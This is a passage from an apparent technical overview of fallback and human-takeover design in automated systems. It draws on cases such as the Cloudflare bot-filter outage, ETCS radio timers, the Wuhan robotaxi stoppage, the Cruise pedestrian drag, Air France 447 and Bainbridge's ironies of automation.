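| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The shield prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often, which the collision figures don't measure. Ranking the movements raised the completion rate, but the difference between the 4% and 3% collision rates could easily be due to chance.

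Zhong and colleagues recommend counting each rung separately, but they report only the total: 8% of attempts used a fallback. It matters whether these were mostly brief stops or mostly calls for help, because each call takes up a person's time. They also report that people intervened in 12% of attempts, more than the 8% that used a fallback, so the last rung can't account for all the interventions.

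The same robots can run the ranking model on a nearby computer, where a typical decision takes 165 milliseconds. In 0.4% of decisions, the ranking took more than 300 milliseconds and the robot continued without it. For a robot making decisions continuously, this happens about every 40 seconds. The shield always runs on the robot itself and takes 14 milliseconds, so a late ranking makes the robot less effective but does not remove any safety rule.

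Researchers rarely measure whether a fallback finishes in time. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use learned models to schedule factories, computers and power stations. In the review, fallbacks and human intervention were easier to find than evidence of complete and timely recovery. One system had a simple backup method that its tests never triggered. Another used its backup, but only for part of the calculation. At the computer maker Lenovo, planners reviewed and changed the schedules, but the published account does not report how often they had to make changes, how many schedules they could handle or whether they met the deadline.

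Liu and colleagues chose the studies for their design lessons, so the review can't show how common these gaps are. It does suggest a simple test: blocking the main system on purpose and measuring how long it takes to get a usable schedule from the backup.

### Blocking requests or letting them through

A web service can't always wait for a backup, because it has to accept or refuse each request within a fraction of a second. Cloudflare's network passes traffic between visitors and many websites, and filters out unwanted bots. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file stopped its bot filter from working. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the file lists the traits a machine-learning model uses to score each visitor. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200, but a database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it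 over the limit.

Cloudflare was replacing its proxy, the program that handles each request, so two versions were running. Both received the same faulty file but responded differently. Other products that lost information they needed also responded in different ways.

| Part of the service | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Crashed and returned an error page | Visitors could not reach sites that depended on the filter |
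| Old proxy | Gave every visitor a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked people, while sites that ignored the score worked normally |
| Access, a login check | Refused most new logins | Nobody got in without a check, and people already logged in could continue |
| Email Security | Continued without one source of sender reputations | The filter caught less spam |

The new proxy failed closed, while the old one kept traffic moving. But the old proxy's default score of zero looked like a real score and marked everyone as a bot. A default at the top of the scale would have let every bot through. A separate value for "no score" would have let each website choose how to handle unscored traffic, just as a status code lets a plant controller treat a missing reading differently from a low one.

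The old proxy had the same fault, but its different design made the effect milder. At 13:05 staff reduced the damage by moving two internal services to the old proxy. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, three hours after the first errors.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. The database produced a new file every five minutes, which was good or bad depending on which part of the database generated it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack.

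Whether a broken check should let every request through (fail open) or block every request (fail closed) depends on the same comparison as whether to act or wait. Blocking everything does less harm once the share of harmful requests passes a threshold. If a bot's visit does as much harm as turning away a customer, the threshold is 50%, and most websites should let everyone in while the filter is down. If letting an intruder into a company's network is 9,999 times as bad as refusing an employee, the threshold is one in 10,000, so the login check should fail closed.

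The share of harmful requests can rise once attackers notice that a filter is down. Attackers may also cause the failure themselves, for instance by sending inputs that make a model too slow to answer. A check that fails open therefore needs a limit on how long it stays open, or a simpler check behind it, such as a cap on requests from each address.

Keeping the last working configuration is often better than either. Each machine had been using a valid file minutes before the faulty one arrived and could have kept it. In 2026, Cloudflare announced that its systems now use the last working configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, they fail open or closed as decided in advance for each case, and the bot filter fails open. New configurations also reach a small share of the traffic first, so that a faulty one does less damage. The company says these changes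 would have prevented the November outage and a second one on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and which it also traced to a configuration change.

Failing stale is the software version of holding the last value, and it needs a time limit for the same reason. A list of bot traits from this morning will still catch most bots this afternoon, but a password list of the same age may admit someone the company dismissed at noon.

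### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to monitor it for malfunctions, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a backup.

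Neither article sets a time limit for detecting a failure or completing a fallback. A stop button doesn't help with a silent failure until someone notices it. Stopping isn't always safe either. In 2023, the air traffic program halted as intended, and the halt led to disruption.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including those in energy and water supply. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft come under separate legislation.

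## Fallback in trains, aircraft, ships and road vehicles

A vehicle's fallback depends mainly on whether it can safely stop where it is, which an aircraft in flight can't do and a car can't do everywhere. A train can usually stop safely because signalling keeps other trains off the track it occupies. A ship can hold its position, but only while its engines and steering work.

### Trains brake when radio contact lapses

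In the radio-based version of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre sends each train permission to travel to a certain point. The train's computer applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop there. A train that loses radio contact therefore still has a limit on how far it can go.

The control centre can no longer shorten that limit, so if a landslide blocks the line, the train may continue towards it on a permission that the centre is trying to withdraw. ETCS therefore has a contact timer, which measures the time since the last valid message. Each railway chooses the time limit and what happens when it runs out, which can be an emergency stop, ordinary braking or no reaction.

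Suppose the limit is 20 seconds and a train loses radio contact at 160 km/h. The train covers about 890 metres before the timer runs out. If its brakes slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second, it needs another 1.4 kilometres to stop, about 2.3 kilometres in total from where it lost contact. A ten-second limit would shorten this by about 440 metres, but short gaps in radio coverage would then stop more trains. Railways can reduce these false alarms by marking known gaps in advance so that trains suspend the timer there.

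Braking is a good default because the train can do it without new information, and the track behind it stays protected. It is less suitable in a long tunnel, especially if there is a fire on board. The timer also detects only silence, so it could not have caught the missing speed limits on the Cambrian lines, where trains were still receiving other messages.

### Uncrewed aircraft follow a route set before takeoff

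An uncrewed aircraft usually has an autopilot on board and a pilot on the ground who sends it instructions by radio. If the radio link fails, the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying, but the pilot can no longer direct it, so operators load a lost-link route before takeoff.

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link typically waits a short time for the link to return. It then flies to a set point at a set height and circles there while it tries to reconnect. If it can't, it flies to a landing site the operator has chosen. Larger uncrewed aircraft also switch their transponder, the device that identifies them on radar, to code 7400, the signal to air traffic controllers that the link is down.

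The main advantage of a fixed route is that controllers can know it beforehand and keep other aircraft away. An autopilot might find a shorter route, but it would be flying where nobody expected it.

The route can also become unsuitable during the flight. Suppose a small drone flies at 15 metres per second and loses its link 5 kilometres from home, with 12 minutes of battery left. In still air it gets home in less than 6 minutes. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second it needs almost 17 minutes, so it runs out of power on the way. A "return home" rule is therefore safe only if the drone keeps checking that it can still get back, and has somewhere closer to land if it can't.

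### A ship chooses a manoeuvre while it waits for its operator

An autonomous ship can often stop and wait for help, but it should not stop next to a burning boat. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested a system that chooses what a vessel should do after an alert, until an operator on shore takes control. An earlier experiment they cite suggests that this handover can take more than 20 seconds on inland vessels, even in simple situations.

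The design follows a draft code for autonomous ships from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Under the draft, a ship that leaves the conditions it can handle must enter a fallback state its designers defined beforehand, and must notify the operator. The operator must be able to take over immediately, and the ship may not change its voyage plan without approval.

After an alert, the system takes one camera image and identifies which parts show water. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and keep a minimum distance from everything else in the image. It numbers the paths and sends the picture to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The model returns the number of one path, or 0 to hold position. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot, about half a metre per second, until the operator takes over or the alert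 clears.

The vessel holds position and notifies the operator if there is no acceptable path, or if the model call times out, returns an error or produces an answer in the wrong format. The operator's joystick works throughout, including while the vessel is following the model's choice.

The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs to real photographs with an image-editing model. At least 11 people rated each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it. The models answered each scene three times, and the system used the majority choice.

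| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to the right | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model did better than the fixed rules, but the margin is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the model's 68%, and 31% to 60% for holding position. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may choose better or answer faster.

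When the model doesn't answer, the vessel holds position by default, and in 22 of the 40 scenes too few raters accepted this. The researchers chose the scenes because they were difficult, so the default should be acceptable more often in ordinary use. But difficult scenes are the ones in which the vessel has to ask the model.

More reasoning time did little to improve descriptions of the scene. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for recognising the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, and took 5.7 seconds on average. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 0.87 and took 59 seconds. GPT-5 with low reasoning graded all the answers, including GPT-5's own, so small differences in score mean little.

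A timeout can't detect when a model answers promptly but misses the hazard. This happened most often with the diver's flag, which is small and easy to mistake for a harmless buoy. About 64% of answers about the flag fell into the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1.4% of answers about fires.

Christensen and colleagues simulated what would happen in the ten fire scenes if the vessel followed the chosen path. After a minute it was 3.5 metres further from the fire on average, while a vessel that kept its course was 4.3 metres closer. Results with the chosen path varied widely, from 19.5 metres further away in one scene to almost a metre closer in another.

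The researchers also made five runs on the water with a small research vessel. They raised the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator on shore then took over and docked the vessel. The runs show that the steps work together, but not how often they would work. The method assumes that the vessel starts from rest. A ferry travelling at five knots would cover 77 metres in 30 seconds, so it would need to slow down before querying the model.

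### What a minimal risk condition is

Road-vehicle rules use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. J3016, the standard on levels of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must reach the condition without help, so a robotaxi can drive with nobody at the wheel.

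J3016 does not specify where the car must stop. The car may stop in its lane, move out of traffic or return to a depot, so a car that stops in the fast lane can satisfy the definition even if a much safer place is 200 metres away.

The car reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes this as the system's response when a driver doesn't take over after a request. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, usually within ten seconds, the car slows down with its hazard lights on. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

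The first version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h and had the car stop in its lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes and for the minimal risk manoeuvre. Where the car stops matters more at the higher speed. At the normal braking limit, a car needs about 4 seconds and 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but 9 seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h. It is then stationary in a lane where other cars approach at 130 km/h.

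### The new UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers cars with a driver on board. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it once it is on the road.

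The forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition.

The two accounts give different dates for the rules taking effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after the vote, while the secretary of the working party responsible for the rules told AFP that they would do so in January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

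The drafters kept revising the fallback requirements until shortly before the vote on the new rules, which are numbered Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to these requirements between the April draft and the final version. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of an annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate, since a stop can lower the risk without minimising it.

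The rules on which stops manufacturers have to report are more important. SAE pointed out in April that the draft required a report if a car failed to reach the mitigated risk condition when it needed to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the draft did not require one if the car reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. If the adopted rules kept this gap, regulators might get no report under this requirement when a car stops in the middle of an elevated road.

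### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped all over Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang of the Chinese news service ECNS. Cars stood on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. Reuters quotes a traffic police officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected.

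The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute trip took almost two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer his calls. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after someone responded to its SOS system.

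Police reported no injuries. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published 100 days after the outage, also describes several such collisions and puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100.

The explanations became more specific over time:

| When | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
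| 1 April | Wuhan police | A "system failure", with the exact cause still under investigation |
| Early April | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University | Probably a break in communication between the cars and the company's computers, and not a fault in the driving software |
| 9 July | Phoenix article | The cars lost their link to the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place |

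The last explanation fits the number of cars that stopped and the automated message about the network. But the article doesn't say who established it, so it carries less weight than a published investigation would.

If the explanation is correct, the fallback worked as its designers intended and still caused the disruption. A train on ETCS needs the radio because its permission to move comes from the control centre, whereas a robotaxi normally steers and brakes with its own computers and uses the link for trip instructions and remote help. Without the link, the car can still detect the road. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over.

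Stopping in place may also have seemed reasonable to designers who pictured a single car losing its signal, since a recovery team can deal with one stopped car. When a shared service fails, every car that depends on it stops at about the same time, and the recovery team has to reach a hundred cars through the traffic jams the cars have caused.

### What changed in China

Shortly after the outage, customer service told Wang's publication that operations in Wuhan had resumed. According to 凤凰网, however, it confirmed on 1 April that the service was suspended throughout the area. In early July, most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks.

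The authorities also suspended permission for robotaxis for several months. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that the permission was in force again.

On 16 June, drafters finished the approval draft of a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems. 凤凰网 reports that this draft requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow the car to leave the problem to remote assistance.

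This addresses the dependence on the cloud, but how well it works depends on what counts as "reasonable". A car that brakes to a halt in its lane also uses only its own system. To prevent a repeat of what happened in Wuhan, regulators would have to test where the cars stop as well as whether they stop without help. For example, they could cut the link to a car on an elevated road and check whether it reaches an exit.

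### When pulling over caused an injury

Moving out of traffic can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath.

The car's software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, for which the planned response was to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 6 metres, reaching more than 7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

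The mistake was to pull over without establishing what the car had hit. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor bump on the side, because it clears the road. More generally, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that many fallbacks start only once the system has inferred which kind of problem it has, so they are only as reliable as that inference.

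If dragging a person is 999 times as bad as needlessly blocking a lane, the rule for comparing action with waiting suggests that a car should stay still when the chance that someone is underneath is above 0.1%. After an unexplained impact, a car without sensors under its body can rarely establish that the chance is below this threshold. A simple policy is to stay still after any impact until a person has checked the scene, but then a car that has only touched a traffic cone will also block the road.

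### Blocking the emergency services

A stopped driverless car can do harm by blocking an ambulance, even if nobody hits the car. On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

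NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions that developers can deal with later. It called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system falls short even though no part has broken. A car that has stopped correctly by its own rules may still be in the way, and it gives no sign that anything is wrong. It therefore has to keep checking for emergency vehicles after it stops, and be able to move again if it is safe.

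Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reported a deadline at the end of July. In the letter itself, NHTSA promised to meet with the companies by then to hear their solutions. The agency named no specific penalty, but said it would keep using its enforcement powers against developers who don't address significant safety concerns.

The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or compare it with the distance the cars drove, so it can't show whether driverless cars obstruct responders more often than human drivers do. Some evidence suggests that the problem was getting worse. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders from cities including San Francisco and Austin told regulators that the fleets, Waymo's in particular, were "backsliding". Their complaints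 included cars that froze on active roads, as many Waymo cars had done during the San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that on 30 July NHTSA announced measures to speed up the introduction of driverless vehicles and asked for comments on new guidance that will cover emergency responders and remote assistance. It also describes a bill in Congress that would go further and require emergency hotlines, enforceable performance standards and geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of marked areas.

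### Stopping in lane, pulling over or continuing slowly

A car that can't continue its trip normally has three options:

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | It needs the fewest working parts and the shortest movement | Other vehicles may hit the car, and it blocks traffic and emergency services |
| Pull over | It clears the lane while the car waits for help | It needs good sensors, working steering and a free space, and can endanger anyone close to the car |
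| Continue slowly | The car can reach an exit or a depot without stopping on a bridge or in a tunnel | A hidden fault has longer to cause a crash, and a slow car may surprise other drivers |

Stopping in lane is best if the car has lost its steering, can't tell what is around it, or may have hit someone, because driving further adds to the danger. The other options are better when the car can still drive well, as the Wuhan cars probably could.

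The choice between stopping in lane and pulling over also depends on how soon help arrives. Let *r* be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits a car stopped in its lane, *s* the same chance at the roadside, and *T* the number of minutes until someone moves the car. Let *q* be the chance that pulling over causes a crash. If all these crashes are equally bad, pulling over is safer when

*q* < (*r* − *s*)*T*

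Suppose, using invented figures, that *r* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 1 in 100,000. If the car waits two hours, as one did in Wuhan, pulling over is safer if it causes a crash less than about 1.1% of the time. If help comes in five minutes, the limit is 0.045%, or about one manoeuvre in 2,200. A company therefore needs to know how quickly its staff respond before choosing a fallback. An outage that affects the whole fleet makes *T* longer for every car, which strengthens the case for pulling over.

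If a vehicle keeps driving slowly after a fault, its speed must suit the fault. Suppose a damaged sensor detects obstacles only 20 metres ahead instead of 40. If the car takes 0.4 seconds to start braking and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it can stop within 40 metres from about 59 km/h, and within 20 metres from about 40 km/h. Driving at 40 km/h is close to normal on a city street, but it creates a new danger on a motorway, where a car behind at 120 km/h closes the gap by 22 metres every second.

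The car's search for a suitable place to stop also needs a limit. Without one, the car might drive for a long time with a worsening fault. The designer could allow two minutes or one kilometre, whichever comes first, and have the car stop in its lane if it hasn't found a place by then. It should stop sooner if another part fails.

Separate hardware can make these options available after more kinds of fault. A small backup computer with its own power supply could store a short path to the roadside, update it several times a second, and follow the latest version if the main computer froze. This applies the Simplex idea to a car. A backup in a chemical plant can use the same cooling valve every time, but the car's stored path may become unsafe within a second or two if a cyclist rides into it. The backup therefore needs at least a simple obstacle sensor of its own, and should brake if the path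 is no longer clear.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish this kind of reaction to a detected fault from planning that keeps several responses open before it is clear which one the car will need. According to their review, developers mostly use reaction for faults inside the car and increasingly use planning for uncertainty about other road users. The two can work together, since planning ahead can ensure that a fallback is still possible when a fault appears.

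Suppose a car is approaching a 3-kilometre stretch of elevated road with no hard shoulder or exit. At 40 km/h, it needs four and a half minutes to cross, longer than the two-minute limit above allows. If its link is already failing at the last exit, the car can leave there and park on a side street. If the link fails halfway across, continuing to the far end is probably safer than stopping in a lane, provided that everything on board still works. The designer should therefore set the limit separately for each stretch of road, and the car should check before entering each one whether it could cross without outside help.

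## Handing the decision to a person on the spot

Besides stopping or driving on slowly, a car with someone in the driver's seat can ask that person to drive. This helps only if the person can take control before the deadline. A driver who has spent an hour reading messages has to do much more in that time than reach for the wheel.

### The steps of a handover

| Step | What the driver does | What the machine has to provide |
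|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices the request | A sound or vibration, because the driver may not be looking at the display |
| Attention | Stops the other activity and looks at the road | No competing distraction, such as a film that keeps playing |
| Understanding | Works out what is wrong and what is nearby | The reason for the request, and a list of what still works |
| Choice | Decides whether to brake, steer or carry on | Enough time, and no display that suggests the wrong action |
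| Action | Moves hands and feet to the controls and uses them | Controls that respond as the driver expects |

These steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel before understanding why the car needs help. Taking the wheel quickly is therefore weak evidence that the earlier steps went well.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that should have prompted the driver to act, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies supplied 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

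The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers generally take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the average was 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A slower takeover can be a good sign, because some drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position.

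The table shows how much some conditions changed the average within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with empty hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

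The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people more than once, and this repetition makes the overall average look better than it should, since a car owner might go months between requests to take over. Only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may be slower because they know they can't get hurt.

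Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About one driver in 370 would then need more than ten seconds. If a fleet made 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 27 drivers a day would miss a ten-second limit. The true number could be higher, because the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't establish how much time is safe.

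### Touching the controls and controlling the car

Several of the studies counted a driver as having taken over once they had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way. Neither movement shows that the driver has understood the situation. In some experiments, drivers who had little time or had to leave a demanding task responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering harshly. Zhang and colleagues measured only the response time, not the quality of the response, so 2.72 seconds is closer to the time drivers need to touch the controls than to the time they need to control the car well.

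One earlier review considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping also usually gives the driver ten seconds to take over. The car must keep driving safely during that time, and must switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else. This removes one distraction, but the car can't switch off a phone the driver is holding.

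If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The top speed allowed since January 2023 is 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At that speed, a car that waits ten seconds for its driver covers 361 metres and then needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit, so it needs more than half a kilometre of clear road.

That is reasonable for an event the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. But if a lorry is standing 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, and at the same braking limit it must start braking within about one second. It has to brake by itself, because a request to the driver would use up the time it needs to brake.

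### Air France 447

An aircraft can't stop in flight to give its pilots time to take over. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at night between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board, and the captain had left the cockpit for a rest break. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

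| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops after sounding for 54 seconds |
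| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The crew never mentioned the stall warning, and BEA concluded that they did not recognise the stall.

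The copilot took the controls almost immediately, a fast takeover by the measure used in driving studies, but the crew did not understand the situation. The flight computers had detected the sudden drop in measured speeds but gave the crew no message identifying this as the problem. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the pilot worry about flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

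The displays may also have contributed to the wrong choice. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars were indicating a slight climb. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them.

The stall warning relied on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft and need enough airflow to work. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the system treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning could not sound. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but this time the measured speeds were low because the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then wrongly raised the nose and the warning stopped.

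The stall warning had sounded for almost a minute before it became intermittent, so this fault can't explain how the stall began. The BEA believes it was probably too late to recover by then. It also found that other crews who lost their speed readings had often dismissed the stall warning as irrelevant, so a different crew might not have prevented the accident.

### When a machine watches for a silent person

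A machine can also monitor whether a person is still responding. A train's dead-man's pedal applies the brakes when the driver releases it, so it works like a watchdog timer whose signal comes from a person. It can fail if the driver collapses and the weight of their leg keeps the pedal down. A pedal that the driver must hold in a middle position reduces this risk, because the brakes apply if it is either released or pressed all the way down.

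A vigilance device instead requires the driver to signal repeatedly. Suppose the driver has to press a button at least once a minute, and the train brakes if the driver ignores a five-second warning. At 160 km/h, a train whose driver collapses just after a press travels 2.9 kilometres before the brakes come on. Halving the interval to 30 seconds reduces this to about 1.6 kilometres but raises the number of presses in an eight-hour shift from 480 to 960.

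After thousands of presses, the movement can become a habit, and a drowsy train driver may keep pressing while missing a signal beside the track. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same weakness in control rooms, where managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A driver vigilance device can require fewer presses if it also counts ordinary driving actions, such as changing the power, as signs that the driver is active. It can also vary the timing or the required response, much as a question-and-answer watchdog does when checking a computer, but a more difficult response takes more of the driver's attention away from the track.

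Cars can monitor the driver's hands or eyes. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand, but the driver may be looking at a phone in the other hand. A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone or closing their eyes, but not whether a driver facing the road is paying attention to it. Drivers may also learn to glance up just long enough to stop the warning.

How much the car needs to check depends on the driver's role. Under the UN rules for driver control assistance systems, which help with driving but don't completely take it over, the driver remains responsible, so the car has to check that the driver is watching the road. When a car drives itself under Regulation 157, the driver can look away, so the car mainly needs to check that the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond.

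### Why a rarely used backup is unreliable

Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do. Designers automate what they can because they consider operators unreliable, then expect those same operators to handle the rest. Operators get little practice on ordinary days but have to take over on unusual ones, when the task is harder.

Physical skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner, and the resulting swings make it harder to tell a fault in the plant from the operator's own mistakes.

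Knowledge fades too. An operator needs to know both how the plant works and what state it is in now. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who has to take over within seconds can't do this.

Watching the automation continuously does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator also can't check every decision in real time if the computer is used because it decides faster and takes in more information than a person can.

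People can still be useful as backups. Bainbridge expected them to stay involved because automating some tasks costs more than the product justifies, and because the public won't accept high-risk systems that have no human component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem, although few of their usual solutions, including procedures and automation, would work without that variation. For example, an operator may shut down a plant safely by a method that isn't in the manual. But the ability to improvise is of little use to an operator who has neither time nor current information.

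*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role, and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained. Greater reliability can make these problems worse by making takeovers rarer. If a car needs its driver to take over once every 20,000 kilometres and its owner drives 10,000 kilometres a year, the owner has to take over once every two years.

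### Warning earlier and handing over less

One reply to Bainbridge is to warn people earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, so that drivers have enough time to take over. This works when the system can predict that it will need help.

Automation can hide a gradual fault by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses air and the car pulls to the left, the steering system can correct a little more each minute until it reaches its limit. The driver then takes over a car that suddenly pulls hard to the left. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual changes. The car could, for example, warn the driver when the steering correction reaches half its limit.

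Partial handover reduces how much a person has to do at once. Bainbridge suggests that when a response needs more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should do some of them and a well-practised operator the rest. A car could keep itself in its lane while the driver decides whether to change lanes or slow down.

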